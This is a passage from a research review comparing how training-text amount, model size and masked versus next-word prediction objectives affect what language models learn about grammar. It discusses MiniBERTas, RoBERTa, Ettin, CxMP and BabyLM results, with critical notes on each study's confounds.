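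On the ambiguous tasks, the models trained on up to 1 billion words mostly learned the superficial rule. Only the RoBERTa model trained on 30 billion words regularly favored grammatical rules, and even it learned the superficial one much of the time. But in tasks like the one above, it usually did not rely on "the", although the word predicted the training labels perfectly.

The researchers also replaced a few of the roughly 10,000 training sentences with ones that fit only the grammatical rule. The billion-word models switched to the grammatical rule when 0.1% to 0.3% of the sentences (about 10 to 30) were of this kind. Models trained on 10 or 100 million words needed 0.3% to 1%. The million-word models never switched completely, even at 1%.

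The results depended heavily on which superficial rule competed with grammar. Without any help, most models relied more on grammar than on sentence length, but much more on capitalisation than on grammar. Thirty billion words is also too precise a threshold, because only one model was trained on that much text and none on an amount between that and 1 billion words. That model also differs from the others in training time and in the kind of text.

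Still, the gap between the controls and the ambiguous tasks is a reason to be cautious about probe scores, because two models could represent the subject's number equally well but differ in how readily they use it. Researchers could use MSGS to test this for the character-code models of the 2022 study, since it needs only a classifier on top of the encoder.

### More text without better syntax scores

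Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021), in *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?*, tested the MiniBERTas with a structural probe, a linear transformation of the vectors trained to put words close together if they are close in the parse tree. The share of grammatical links that the probe recovers rises from 56% with 1 million words of pretraining text to 61% with 10 million, 69% with 100 million and 74% with 1 billion. They also fine-tuned the models for parsing. Accuracy rises from 65.5% to 79.9%, 84.0% and 85.7% across the same four sizes, with most of the gain coming by 10 million words.

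They also used SyntaxGym, a collection of six groups of tests that check whether a model assigns a higher probability to the right continuation. The billion-word models scored highest in only three groups. They did especially badly on tests of subordinate clauses, where the 10-million-word and 100-million-word models clearly beat them and even the million-word models matched them.

The method may explain this last result. SyntaxGym was designed for left-to-right models, so Pérez-Mayos and colleagues showed RoBERTa only the words before the position being tested and put blanks in that position and all later ones. In one test, the model should give a full stop a lower probability after "Because the students did not like the material" than after the same words without "because", since "because" calls for a second clause. But the input ends with two blanks, one for the full stop and one for the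 marker that ends the sentence. A model could use the number of blanks to predict a full stop, with or without "because". If the billion-word models are better at using this clue, they will do worse on the test. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues mention that the blanks reveal the sentence's length, but they don't connect this to the poor scores.

Scores also vary between models trained on the same amount of text. Two of the 100-million-word models differ by 15 points on the SyntaxGym average, and the better one scores higher than all three billion-word models. This variation isn't purely random, because models within each group also differ in batch size and training steps. Still, a lucky run could easily look like a real effect in a comparison of single models, such as the comparisons of objectives described earlier.

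The billion-word models had one consistent advantage. Extra words between two related parts of a sentence lowered every model's scores, but theirs fell least.

### Testing a model while it trains

Another way to study learning is to save copies of one model throughout its training and test each copy. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, re-created the smaller RoBERTa and saved about 62 copies over a million training steps. The model made nearly three passes through 46 billion tokens of text, processing about 131 billion tokens in total. The table shows how much of the training it needed to reach 97% of its best score on various tests.

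| Test | Share of training needed |
|---|---|
| CoLA (after fine-tuning) | 16% |
| Probes for grammar and names | 20% |
| Film reviews, SST-2 (after fine-tuning) | 32% |
| BLiMP | 36% |
| Facts and common sense | mostly over 50% |

Many reasoning abilities never appeared. For example, the model did no better than guessing when comparing the sizes of objects. Performance on MNLI even fell slightly near the end of training.

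The threshold makes learning look a little faster than it was. Liu, Wang and colleagues define it as 97% of the best score, although they also describe it as 97% of the improvement. If an untrained model scores 60 and the best copy scores 95, the threshold is about 92, which the model reaches after only 92% of its improvement.

A more serious problem is that the first pass through the text ended 36% of the way through training. Until then, every extra step also added new text, so the early gains can't be attributed to longer training alone.

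Their other experiments separate the two better. They trained further models for the same number of steps on 4 GB and 12 GB of Wikipedia (roughly 0.9 and 2.7 billion tokens). Tripling the text made little difference on any kind of test, including questions about facts from Wikipedia. Training on a 36 GB mixture of Wikipedia, news and stories improved results on every kind. The researchers conclude that variety may matter more than quantity. The comparison within Wikipedia fits that conclusion, but the mixture was also three times as large as the full Wikipedia, so its advantage could come from its variety or its size.

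Other studies of training over time agree on the order of learning. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) reports that RoBERTa's scores on part-of-speech tagging and parsing peak after 30 to 60 passes through the text, while its scores on recognising names and identifying who did what to whom keep improving. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) finds that a masked model acquires syntax in two abrupt steps. First, some of its attention begins to follow grammatical links between words, and then its accuracy on difficult grammatical examples jumps.

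### How RoBERTa improved on BERT

The best-known evidence on the effects of more text and longer training comes from RoBERTa, which Liu and colleagues trained in 2019 using the same design as the larger BERT model. The first RoBERTa row below includes all their changes to the training procedure, and the later rows add more text and then longer training.

| Model | Text | Steps | MNLI | SST-2 | SQuAD 2.0 |
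|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, larger version | 13 GB | 1,000,000 | 86.6 | 93.7 | 81.8 |
| RoBERTa | 16 GB | 100,000 | 89.0 | 95.3 | 87.3 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 100,000 | 89.3 | 95.6 | 87.7 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 300,000 | 90.0 | 96.1 | 88.7 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 500,000 | 90.2 | 96.4 | 89.4 |

(The two figures for the smaller corpus describe essentially the same books and Wikipedia articles.)

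RoBERTa's largest improvement came before Liu and colleagues added any text. They credit it to their design choices, such as dropping next sentence prediction and changing which words were masked on each pass, but part of it must be due to more training. RoBERTa's batches were so much larger that even its shortest run processed about 800 million sequences, compared with BERT's 256 million, most of which were short.

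With the number of steps fixed, ten times as much text raised MNLI by only 0.3 points. Training five times as long then raised it by another 0.9. On SQuAD 2.0, the gains were 0.4 and 1.7. Longer training therefore helped more than extra text, but no model was trained for 500,000 steps on the original 16 GB of books and articles, so we can't tell whether longer training would have helped as much without the extra text.

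These are also broad tests of understanding, on which Zhang and colleagues found continuing gains. The RoBERTa comparison provides little evidence of how much of the improvement was in grammar. The CoLA score rose from 60.6 for BERT to 68.0 for the final RoBERTa, but that difference combines the effects of the new training recipe, the extra text and the longer training.

### Larger models

Recent evidence on size comes mostly from models that predict the next word, because few researchers now train masked models at many sizes. In the 2022 comparison of objectives, increasing model size from 39 million to 125 million parameters raised MLM's GLUE average by about five points, but this range of sizes is narrow by current standards.

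Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, tested 23 next-word models with between 135 million and 32 billion parameters. Their measure of linguistic competence averages three parts: word meaning in context, grammar (BLiMP) and sentence meaning. They compared it with knowledge of facts that the model has to recall without a source text. On a scale from 0 to 1, they fitted straight lines to the scores against the logarithm of model size:

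$$\text{score} = a + b \log(\text{size}), \qquad b_{\text{language}} = 0.029, \quad b_{\text{facts}} = 0.059$$

Linguistic competence rises about half as steeply with model size as factual knowledge does. If the scores were fitted to the natural logarithm of size, as their spread suggests, a model ten times as large would score about 7 points higher out of 100 on linguistic competence and 14 points higher on factual knowledge. Size explains 81% of the variation in factual knowledge but only about half of that in linguistic competence.

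Grammar improves even less than the shallower slope suggests. The smallest model scores 79.1 on BLiMP and the two largest score 81.2 and 82.9. A straight line fitted to all 23 BLiMP scores is practically flat. Nearly all the growth in "linguistic competence" comes from the other two parts, especially sentence meaning, where the score rises from 41 to 81. The models did those tasks without any fine-tuning, and the smallest one was at chance on MNLI, so some of the improvement may come from handling the question format better.

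Even the smallest of these models had trained on far more text than the MiniBERTas and may have reached the limit of what BLiMP can measure, so their flat scores do not show that grammar is the same at every size. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a set of minimal pairs in Quebec French, does find that accuracy rises with the logarithm of model size. The difference could come from harder pairs or from the smaller share of French in most training text.

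The models also come from seven families with different training data, so they differ in more than size. Collado-Montañez and colleagues acknowledge that design and data matter. For example, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scores within two points of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Grammatical form and what it means

*CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) tests whether a model understands what a grammatical pattern conveys, which BLiMP leaves out. For example, "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" implies that helping Emma is harder than helping Lisa. The model passes if it gives that inference a higher probability, as a continuation of the sentence, than the same statement with the names exchanged. The test covers nine patterns, and when people judged a sample of the items, the majority chose the intended answer 97% of the time.

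Oba and Sugawara studied size with the Pythia family, next-word models that range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and share the same training data. On most patterns, the smaller models scored near chance, and scores began to rise at around 1.4 billion parameters. Scores on "let alone" and on sentences like "the harder you work, the stronger you become" improved substantially only in the larger models. Two patterns did not follow the trend. Human judges also disagreed about one of them, the difference between "kicked the ball" and "kicked at the ball", so the test items may be unclear.

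The data comparison used two series of models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. Going from 50 billion to 300 billion tokens made little difference, with most of the nine patterns staying level or getting slightly worse. Between 300 billion and 1 trillion tokens, all nine improved. The two steps seem to use different collections of web text and slightly different model sizes, so it is risky to treat them as one smooth curve that suddenly turns upward.

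OLMo-2, a next-word model with 7 or 13 billion parameters, kept learning about language long after its BLiMP score levelled off. In copies saved during training, the BLiMP score reached about 80% by 50 billion tokens, roughly 1% of the training, and then rose only a point or two. The CxMP score kept rising gradually until training ended, after several trillion tokens.

The one useful comparison of masked models is between two sizes of RoBERTa trained on the same 160 GB of text. The model with 125 million parameters scored 57.3% on CxMP, where guessing gives 50%, and the model with 355 million scored 67.4%. This ten-point difference is large for less than a threefold increase in size, but it rests on one model of each size.

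*Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that larger models depend less on structural features and more on meaning in "impossible" languages, which researchers create by altering real ones in ways no human language would allow. If the same held for ordinary text, a larger model's better scores would not always be a sign of better grammar.

Across published studies, more training text is associated with a very small improvement on BLiMP. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, fitted a linear regression to 134 average scores and found an increase of 0.002 points per additional billion units of training data, or about two points per trillion. Scores rise steeply and then flatten, so a straight line fits them poorly, and this figure mostly describes the flat part.

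### Had the compared objectives already levelled off?

Most of Zhang and colleagues' probe scores have nearly levelled off at 100 million words of training text. The 2022 comparison of objectives used a corpus about 27 times as large, so it may have missed large differences in how much text each objective needs. For example, if MLM needed 10 million words to learn to represent the subject's number and the ASCII objective needed 200 million, both models would have had more than enough text, and their probe scores would have been similar.

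There are reasons to doubt this inference. Zhang and colleagues measured only MLM models, on different probes. The levelling-off also concerns the amount of distinct text, and the 2022 models had a lot of text but little training. They processed only about 5 billion tokens, while the model in *Probing Across Time* took about 26 billion to reach 97% of its best probe scores. The comparison is rough because the 2022 models used much smaller batches and so made more weight updates per token. But they may have been well short of the point where longer training stops helping.

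CoLA results provide some evidence that the objectives differ in more than how quickly models learn from them. First Char trailed MLM on CoLA by about eight points in both the 2022 study and the 2023 study, which used more text and longer training. If First Char were only slower, the gap should have narrowed. CoLA scores were also among the first to level off in *Probing Across Time*, so the 2023 models were probably past the early stages of learning what CoLA requires.

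A direct test would be to pre-train MLM, First Char and ASCII models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, with several runs of each and the same number of training steps. If the ASCII model's learning curve had the same shape as MLM's but it needed, say, ten times as much text to reach each score, the objective would mainly affect how much text a model needs. If the ASCII model levelled off at a lower score, models trained on the coarser labels would be unable to learn some of what MLM teaches, at least at that model size and training time.

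## Does predicting masked words beat predicting the next word when data and size are equal?

Models that predict ASCII codes or first characters exist only for research. In practice, the main alternative to MLM is causal language modelling (CLM). The two losses look much alike:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLM}}(\mathbf{x}) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_{\theta}(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}(\mathbf{x}) = -\sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} \log p_{\theta}(x_i \mid \tilde{\mathbf{x}})$$

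The CLM loss covers all $T$ tokens of the text, and the MLM loss covers only the positions chosen for masking.

If each word counts as one token, a CLM model makes nine predictions for the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". An MLM model makes one or two at BERT's masking rate of 15%, and three or four at a rate of 40%. But the MLM predictions are better informed because they can use words on both sides. When the CLM model predicts "keys", its only context is "The", which doesn't indicate a plural, whereas an MLM model can infer the plural from "are". The words before "are" are enough to determine that the verb is plural, so both tasks reward learning subject-verb agreement.

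CLM models also normally use one-way attention, in which each token's vector draws only on earlier tokens. Otherwise the next token would be visible at the position that predicts it. One-way attention is convenient but not necessary for next-word prediction. *ENTP* (2024) describes an encoder that predicts the next token by recomputing full attention over all the preceding tokens at every step, which takes much more compute. The paper attributes ordinary decoders' trouble with an artificial counting task to one-way attention rather than to the wording of the prompt.

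If a masked language model beats a causal language model trained on the same text, the reason could be the prediction task or the two-way context. The causal model has the advantage of making more predictions from that text.

### Thirty-eight models and one stream of text

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained 38 models with 210 million, 610 million or 1 billion parameters. In the main comparison, every model processed the same 100 billion tokens of English web text in the same order. They then fine-tuned the models on 12 datasets, trying six learning rates and five random seeds, for more than 15,000 runs.

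The table compares CLM with MLM at a masking rate of 40%. Labelling names means marking the people, places and organisations in a text.

| Type of task | 210M, MLM | 210M, CLM | 610M, MLM | 610M, CLM | 1B, MLM | 1B, CLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 84.9 | 82.8 | 87.0 | 83.6 | 88.2 | 82.7 |
| Labelling names | 92.1 | 92.2 | 92.2 | 92.7 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Answering questions | 49.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 42.1 | 70.3 | 44.5 |
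| Retrieving documents | 75.8 | 72.8 | 79.6 | 76.2 | 80.0 | 78.7 |

MLM's lead in classification comes almost entirely from tasks with two sentences. On SST-2, where the model classifies a single sentence from a film review, MLM leads by less than half a point at every size. On MNLI, where the model compares two sentences, the lead grows with size, from 4.2 to 7.1 to 12.5 points.

Another oddity is that the CLM models' MNLI scores fall from 75.5 at 610 million parameters to 71.9 at 1 billion. Fine-tuning is a more likely cause than the larger model having learned less English from the same text. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fine-tuned every model with two-way attention, which the CLM models had never used. This lasted at most 1,000 steps of 32 examples, less than a tenth of MNLI's training set, and the CLM models had to learn to use the words to the right of each position from those examples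 alone.

The question-answering average exaggerates the gap for a similar reason. On ReCoRD, a dataset of questions about news stories, the 610-million-parameter CLM model scored 0.4, while the MLM model scored 39.9. A score that close to zero suggests fine-tuning failed. Without ReCoRD, MLM's lead at this size shrinks from 21 points to 11 but is still large.

CLM's lead in labelling names at 610 million parameters is less certain. CLM scored 92.7 and MLM with 40% masking scored 92.2, but MLM with 20% masking scored 92.8. The researchers trained one model for each combination of size, objective and masking rate, so differences of half a point may be due to chance.

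### Why CLM is ahead early in training

Early in training, CLM models did better than MLM models on all four types of task. After 5,000 of the 42,000 steps, the 610-million-parameter CLM model led its MLM counterpart by six points in sentence classification and by nearly 11 in document retrieval. The MLM model had overtaken it in classification by step 10,000 and in retrieval by step 20,000. In labelling names, the CLM model stayed slightly ahead until the end of training.

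The number of predictions could explain much of the early lead. With 40% masking, an MLM model needs 5,000 steps to make as many predictions as a CLM model makes in 2,000. The saved copies of the models allow this comparison:

| Type of task | MLM, 2,000 steps | CLM, 2,000 steps | MLM, 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 68.2 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| Labelling names | 86.8 | 89.5 | 89.4 |
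| Answering questions | 17.0 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| Retrieving documents | 30.6 | 47.8 | 54.5 |

With equal numbers of predictions, the models perform about equally on three types of task, and MLM is ahead in retrieval. The comparison is not perfectly fair to CLM, because the MLM model had processed two and a half times as much text by step 5,000, and the learning rate was still rising during the first 2,000 steps. Even so, CLM's early advantage seems to come more from the amount of training signal than from its quality.

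### Choosing the masking rate

A higher masking rate gives an MLM more predictions per text but less context for each one. BERT's rate of 15% was one compromise, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that the best rate depends on the task and model size. Raising the rate from 20% to 50% improved the largest model's retrieval score from 79.2 to 82.0 but lowered the smallest model's question-answering score from 51.7 to 48.7.

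Some of their results are hard to attribute to the masking rate. The largest model scored 68.4 on question answering with 20% masking, 62.0 with 30% and 70.3 with 40%. The 610-million-parameter model had a smaller dip at 30%. The researchers describe a U-shaped curve, but they did only one training run at each point, so a few poor runs could produce the same shape.

The masking rate can also change during training. Edman and Fraser (2025), in *Mask and You Shall Receive*, trained small encoders on 10 million words for the BabyLM challenge. They compared a constant rate of 15% with one that fell steadily from 40% to 15%. Averaged over three runs, the falling rate raised the MNLI score from 59.1 to 61.8 but left the score on BLiMP, the test of grammatical minimal pairs, almost unchanged (70.7 and 70.8).

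They then varied which words the program masks. Every 200 batches, it checks how often the model has correctly predicted each entry in the vocabulary, then masks the easy ones less often and the difficult ones more often. Over time, it masked adverbs, verbs, numbers and conjunctions such as "because" more often. It masked particles less, probably because the most common one, "to", is easy to guess before a verb. Adaptive masking with a falling overall rate scored 71.3 on BLiMP, half a point better than ordinary masking. With a constant rate it scored 70.0, slightly worse than ordinary masking. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, other strong BabyLM systems used masked diffusion, a form of masked training in which the masking rate varies widely between examples.

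### CLM first, then MLM

Since CLM learns faster at first and MLM ends up ahead on most tasks, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried training models with one after the other. They kept total training at 42,000 steps and model size at 610 million parameters.

| CLM steps, then MLM steps | Classifying sentences | Labelling names | Answering questions | Retrieving documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 42,000 | 87.0 | 92.2 | 62.8 | 79.6 |
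| 10,000, then 32,000 | 87.9 | 93.1 | 67.8 | 79.9 |
| 21,000, then 21,000 | 87.6 | 92.9 | 59.5 | 79.7 |
| 32,000, then 10,000 | 87.1 | 92.9 | 61.4 | 79.8 |
| 42,000, then 0 | 83.6 | 92.7 | 42.1 | 76.2 |

Spending about a quarter of the steps on CLM gave the best result for every type of task, but two details make the advantage less impressive. Most of the five-point question-answering gain comes from the erratic ReCoRD scores, and the gain on the other two datasets averages 1.6 points. The 40% masking rate also wasn't the best for pure MLM at this size on any type of task, though it nearly matched the best in retrieval. With 20% masking, pure MLM scored 87.6 on sentence classification and 92.8 on name labelling, both within 0.3 points of the mixed schedule.

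With the mixed schedule, the model also makes about 36% more predictions than with pure MLM on the same amount of text. That may be why the schedule works, rather than because the model learns something from CLM that it can't learn from MLM.

In another experiment, the researchers took a CLM model and an MLM model and trained both further with MLM. After 2,000 steps, the former CLM model was still behind the other on everything except labelling names. After 22,000 steps, it led by 0.9 points in classifying sentences and 0.6 in labelling names, was about level in retrieval, and trailed by one point in answering questions. The further training therefore mostly fixed the weaknesses it had after CLM training. But switching to MLM changed both the task and the direction of attention, so it is unclear which of the two had caused those weaknesses.

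*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) tests a different order. It starts from English and French ModernBERT encoders, trains them for a while on next-word prediction (CLM), and then returns to masked-word prediction (MLM). As the title states, this detour improves continued pretraining. The study also tests the reverse as a control, training a decoder on masked-word prediction for a while before returning to next-word prediction.

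### Matched pairs trained on up to two trillion tokens

*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with far more training. Its Ettin suite pairs an encoder with a decoder at each of six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair have the same architecture, text and training recipe, and differ only in the objective and the direction of attention. Most of the models processed about 2 trillion tokens, and the largest two processed a third of that.

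Encoders did better than decoders on MNLI and document retrieval at every size. On MNLI, the encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2, and the decoder with 400 million scored 88.2. Decoders did better on average on ten tasks that mostly involve continuing a text or choosing a continuation. At 400 million parameters, the decoder averaged 53.1 on these tasks and the encoder averaged 48.2.

Weller and colleagues found an MNLI gap of 3.1 points at 400 million parameters, less than half the gap that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found at 610 million. Weller and colleagues pre-trained for about 20 times as long and allowed up to four passes over MNLI in fine-tuning, instead of a small part of one. Either the longer pre-training or the longer fine-tuning could explain the smaller gap.

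They also took the finished models and trained each on 50 billion more tokens with the opposite objective. For decoders, this was a variant of MLM in which the vector just before a masked token has to predict it. These are the results for the models with 400 million parameters:

| Training | MNLI | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| MLM only | 91.3 | 42.2 |
| MLM, then CLM | 89.4 | 39.7 |
| CLM, then MLM | 87.6 | 41.4 |
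| CLM only | 88.2 | 39.9 |

At all six model sizes, the objective a model is trained on first matters more for MNLI, and the one it is trained on last matters more for retrieval. An encoder converted into a decoder keeps a small lead on MNLI over a model that was always a decoder, so some of what masked training teaches seems to survive a switch to next-word prediction. The extra text can't easily explain this lead, because decoders that got the same extra text in masked form hardly improved on MNLI. In retrieval, by contrast, a decoder makes up most of its deficit after a short period of masked training with two-way attention.

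Weller and colleagues conclude that switching objectives does not match using the right one from the start, which seems to contradict Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues. They suggest that CLM followed by MLM does better only when training is short, because CLM learns from every token. The studies also differ in the share of training that was masked. Both teams gave a finished CLM model roughly 50 billion tokens of masked training, but this was a third of all its training in one study and about 2% in the other. The masking rates were 40% and 15% respectively, so one model made almost three times as many masked predictions as the other.

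### Testing grammar

Neither study provides much evidence about grammar. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did not test grammaticality, and Weller and colleagues reported scores on CoLA, the acceptability task, only for encoders.

In 2018, shortly before BERT appeared, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman compared what four training objectives teach LSTM networks about syntax, holding the amount and type of text constant. The objectives included language modelling and translation, but not masked prediction. Probes for parts of speech and other syntactic labels worked best on the language models' vectors, even when those models had trained on relatively little text. Untrained networks also did strikingly well when the probes had plenty of labelled examples.

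The Ettin results include two pronoun tests, which depend partly on working out who did what. On WinoGender, where guessing gives 50, the encoder with 400 million parameters scored 70.3 and the decoder 55.3. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, a similar test, the same decoder was slightly ahead, 71.8 to 70.7. The encoder's lead on WinoGender is therefore weak evidence that encoders are better at interpreting pronouns.

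BabyLM provides more direct evidence, because all its entries take BLiMP. The challenge's own corpora, as Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, describe them, consist mostly of transcribed or scripted speech, and 10 million words corresponds to a child's first two to five years. Charpentier and Samuel (2024), in *GPT or BERT*, list the BLiMP scores of their own model, two earlier masked models and the organisers' baselines:

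| Model | Objective | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' encoder, 2024 | MLM | 60.6 | 69.2 |
| Organisers' decoder, 2024 | CLM | 69.8 | 73.1 |
| LTG-BERT, 2023 | MLM | 80.6 | 85.3 |
| ELC-BERT, 2023 | MLM | 80.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 | mostly MLM, some CLM | 81.2 | 86.1 |

In the first two rows, the baseline decoder, trained with CLM, scores nine points higher than the baseline encoder on BLiMP, which tests grammar. But the organisers based their encoder on LTG-BERT, which itself scored 20 points higher with 10 million words. Charpentier and Samuel attribute most of their own lead over the baselines to the baselines' smaller training budget. If they are right, the amount of training changes BLiMP scores by much more than nine points.

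*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) concludes that combining the two objectives "clearly improves performance over single objective baselines". GPT-BERT, which combines them, won both text-only tracks. But its BLiMP lead over the well-trained masked models is only 0.6 points with 10 million words and 0.3 with 100 million, and the models differ in more than their objectives. GPT-BERT has a modified architecture, and the 2024 rules limited the number of words but let entrants choose the text. Charpentier and Samuel replaced two thirds of the BabyLM corpus with educational web pages and machine-written textbooks. The choice of text can have a large effect, since training only on the machine-written part lowered BLiMP by 7.1 points.

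The MiniBERTas trained on 10 million words, discussed in the previous section, were at chance on islands. With the same number of words, GPT-BERT scored 69.8 and ELC-BERT, trained only with masking, scored 67.9. The MiniBERTas' failure was therefore not simply due to a lack of text.

Part of the improvement may come from repetition. GPT-BERT's smaller model processed about 16 billion tokens, or about a thousand passes over its 10 million words. The 2025 rules allowed only ten passes. The organisers' GPT-BERT for that year scored 70.4 on BLiMP, 11 points below the original, although perhaps two of those points come from how Charpentier and Samuel calculated BLiMP scores. Edman and Fraser's submitted model with adaptive masking scored 71.4.

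*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* later reported a purely causal model, a decoder that runs its text through the same layer 16 times. Trained for ten passes over 10 million words, it beat both GPT-BERT and the adaptive-masking model on BLiMP, but the adaptive-masking model had the better average over five tests. The entries again had the same word limit but were not trained on the same text. Edman and Fraser, for example, replaced the speech addressed to children with machine-generated sentences, paraphrases and contradictions.

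### Separating the task from the context

GPT-BERT trains one network, with one set of weights, on both masked language modeling (MLM) and causal language modeling (CLM), which predicts the next word. In ordinary MLM, the vector at a masked position predicts the word at that position. Charpentier and Samuel shift the prediction by one, so that the vector at position 4 predicts a masked word at position 5, just as it predicts the word at position 5 in CLM. Only the input and the direction of attention differ between the two tasks.

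The researchers varied the share of masked and causal training while keeping everything else the same, then tested each model with one-way and two-way attention. This comes closer to separating the effects of task and context than any comparison of already trained encoders and decoders.

When models were tested with two-way attention, the best BLiMP score came from one trained with one part causal prediction to seven parts masked. Adding 6.25% masked training to a causal model raised its two-way BLiMP score by 4.2 points. Much of this gain probably comes from learning to use two-way attention at all, since a purely causal model is never trained with it.

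When tested with one-way context, the best models were those trained with equal shares of causal and masked prediction, or with one part causal to three parts masked. They did better than the purely causal model with the same context, so masked training had taught them something useful beyond how to read the words on the right. All the models except the purely causal one did worse with one-way context than with two-way, so the context at test time also matters.

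The same experiment supports the earlier suspicion about fine-tuning. Giving the purely causal model two-way attention during fine-tuning improved its MNLI score by only 0.7 points, which is within the noise. When masked prediction made up 6.25% of pre-training, the improvement was 1.2 points, and with larger shares it exceeded three points. A model apparently needs some pre-training with two-way context to make good use of it in fine-tuning.

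BLiMP scores are also hard to compare between masked and causal models. A masked model's log probabilities for each word, unlike a causal model's, don't add up to the log probability of the sentence, because the model predicts each word with all the others visible. In "The boys eat", the model uses "boys" to predict "eat" and "eat" to predict "boys", so the sum counts their agreement twice. A difference of a few points between the two kinds of model may therefore reflect the scoring method as much as their knowledge of grammar.

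### What grammatical patterns convey

Masked models have a clearer lead on CxMP, the test of what patterns like "let alone" imply. Oba and Sugawara compared two RoBERTa models with two causal models on this test, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Objective | Parameters | Training text | CxMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, smaller | MLM | 125 million | 160 GB | 57.3 |
| GPT-2, medium | CLM | 345 million | 40 GB | 53.7 |
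| RoBERTa, larger | MLM | 355 million | 160 GB | 67.4 |
| Pythia | CLM | 410 million | 825 GB | 54.4 |

The larger RoBERTa beats Pythia by 13 points, though it was trained on a fifth as much text. Even the smaller RoBERTa beats Pythia, with less than a third of its parameters. Oba and Sugawara suggest that MLM helps models connect form with meaning by using context on both sides.

However, the comparison does not control for data, and it is misleading to say that Pythia had "more data". Its corpus is larger, but it went through that corpus only about once, processing some 300 billion tokens. If the published RoBERTa models followed the longest schedule, about 2 trillion tokens, they processed almost seven times as many tokens as Pythia. The two would have made about the same number of predictions, because RoBERTa predicts only 15% of its tokens.

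The models also differ in how much of the text they can use during the test. In "Helping Emma is more difficult than helping Lisa", a causal model has to predict "Emma" before "more difficult" appears, while RoBERTa predicts each name with the rest of the text visible. Some of RoBERTa's lead could therefore come from using context on both sides during the test and not from better knowledge of "let alone".

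Weller and colleagues released their paired models, with 236 saved copies of each from different points in training. Running BLiMP and CxMP on them would compare MLM with CLM on grammar while holding the text, size and amount of training fixed. It would also show whether models learn grammar sooner with one objective than with the other.
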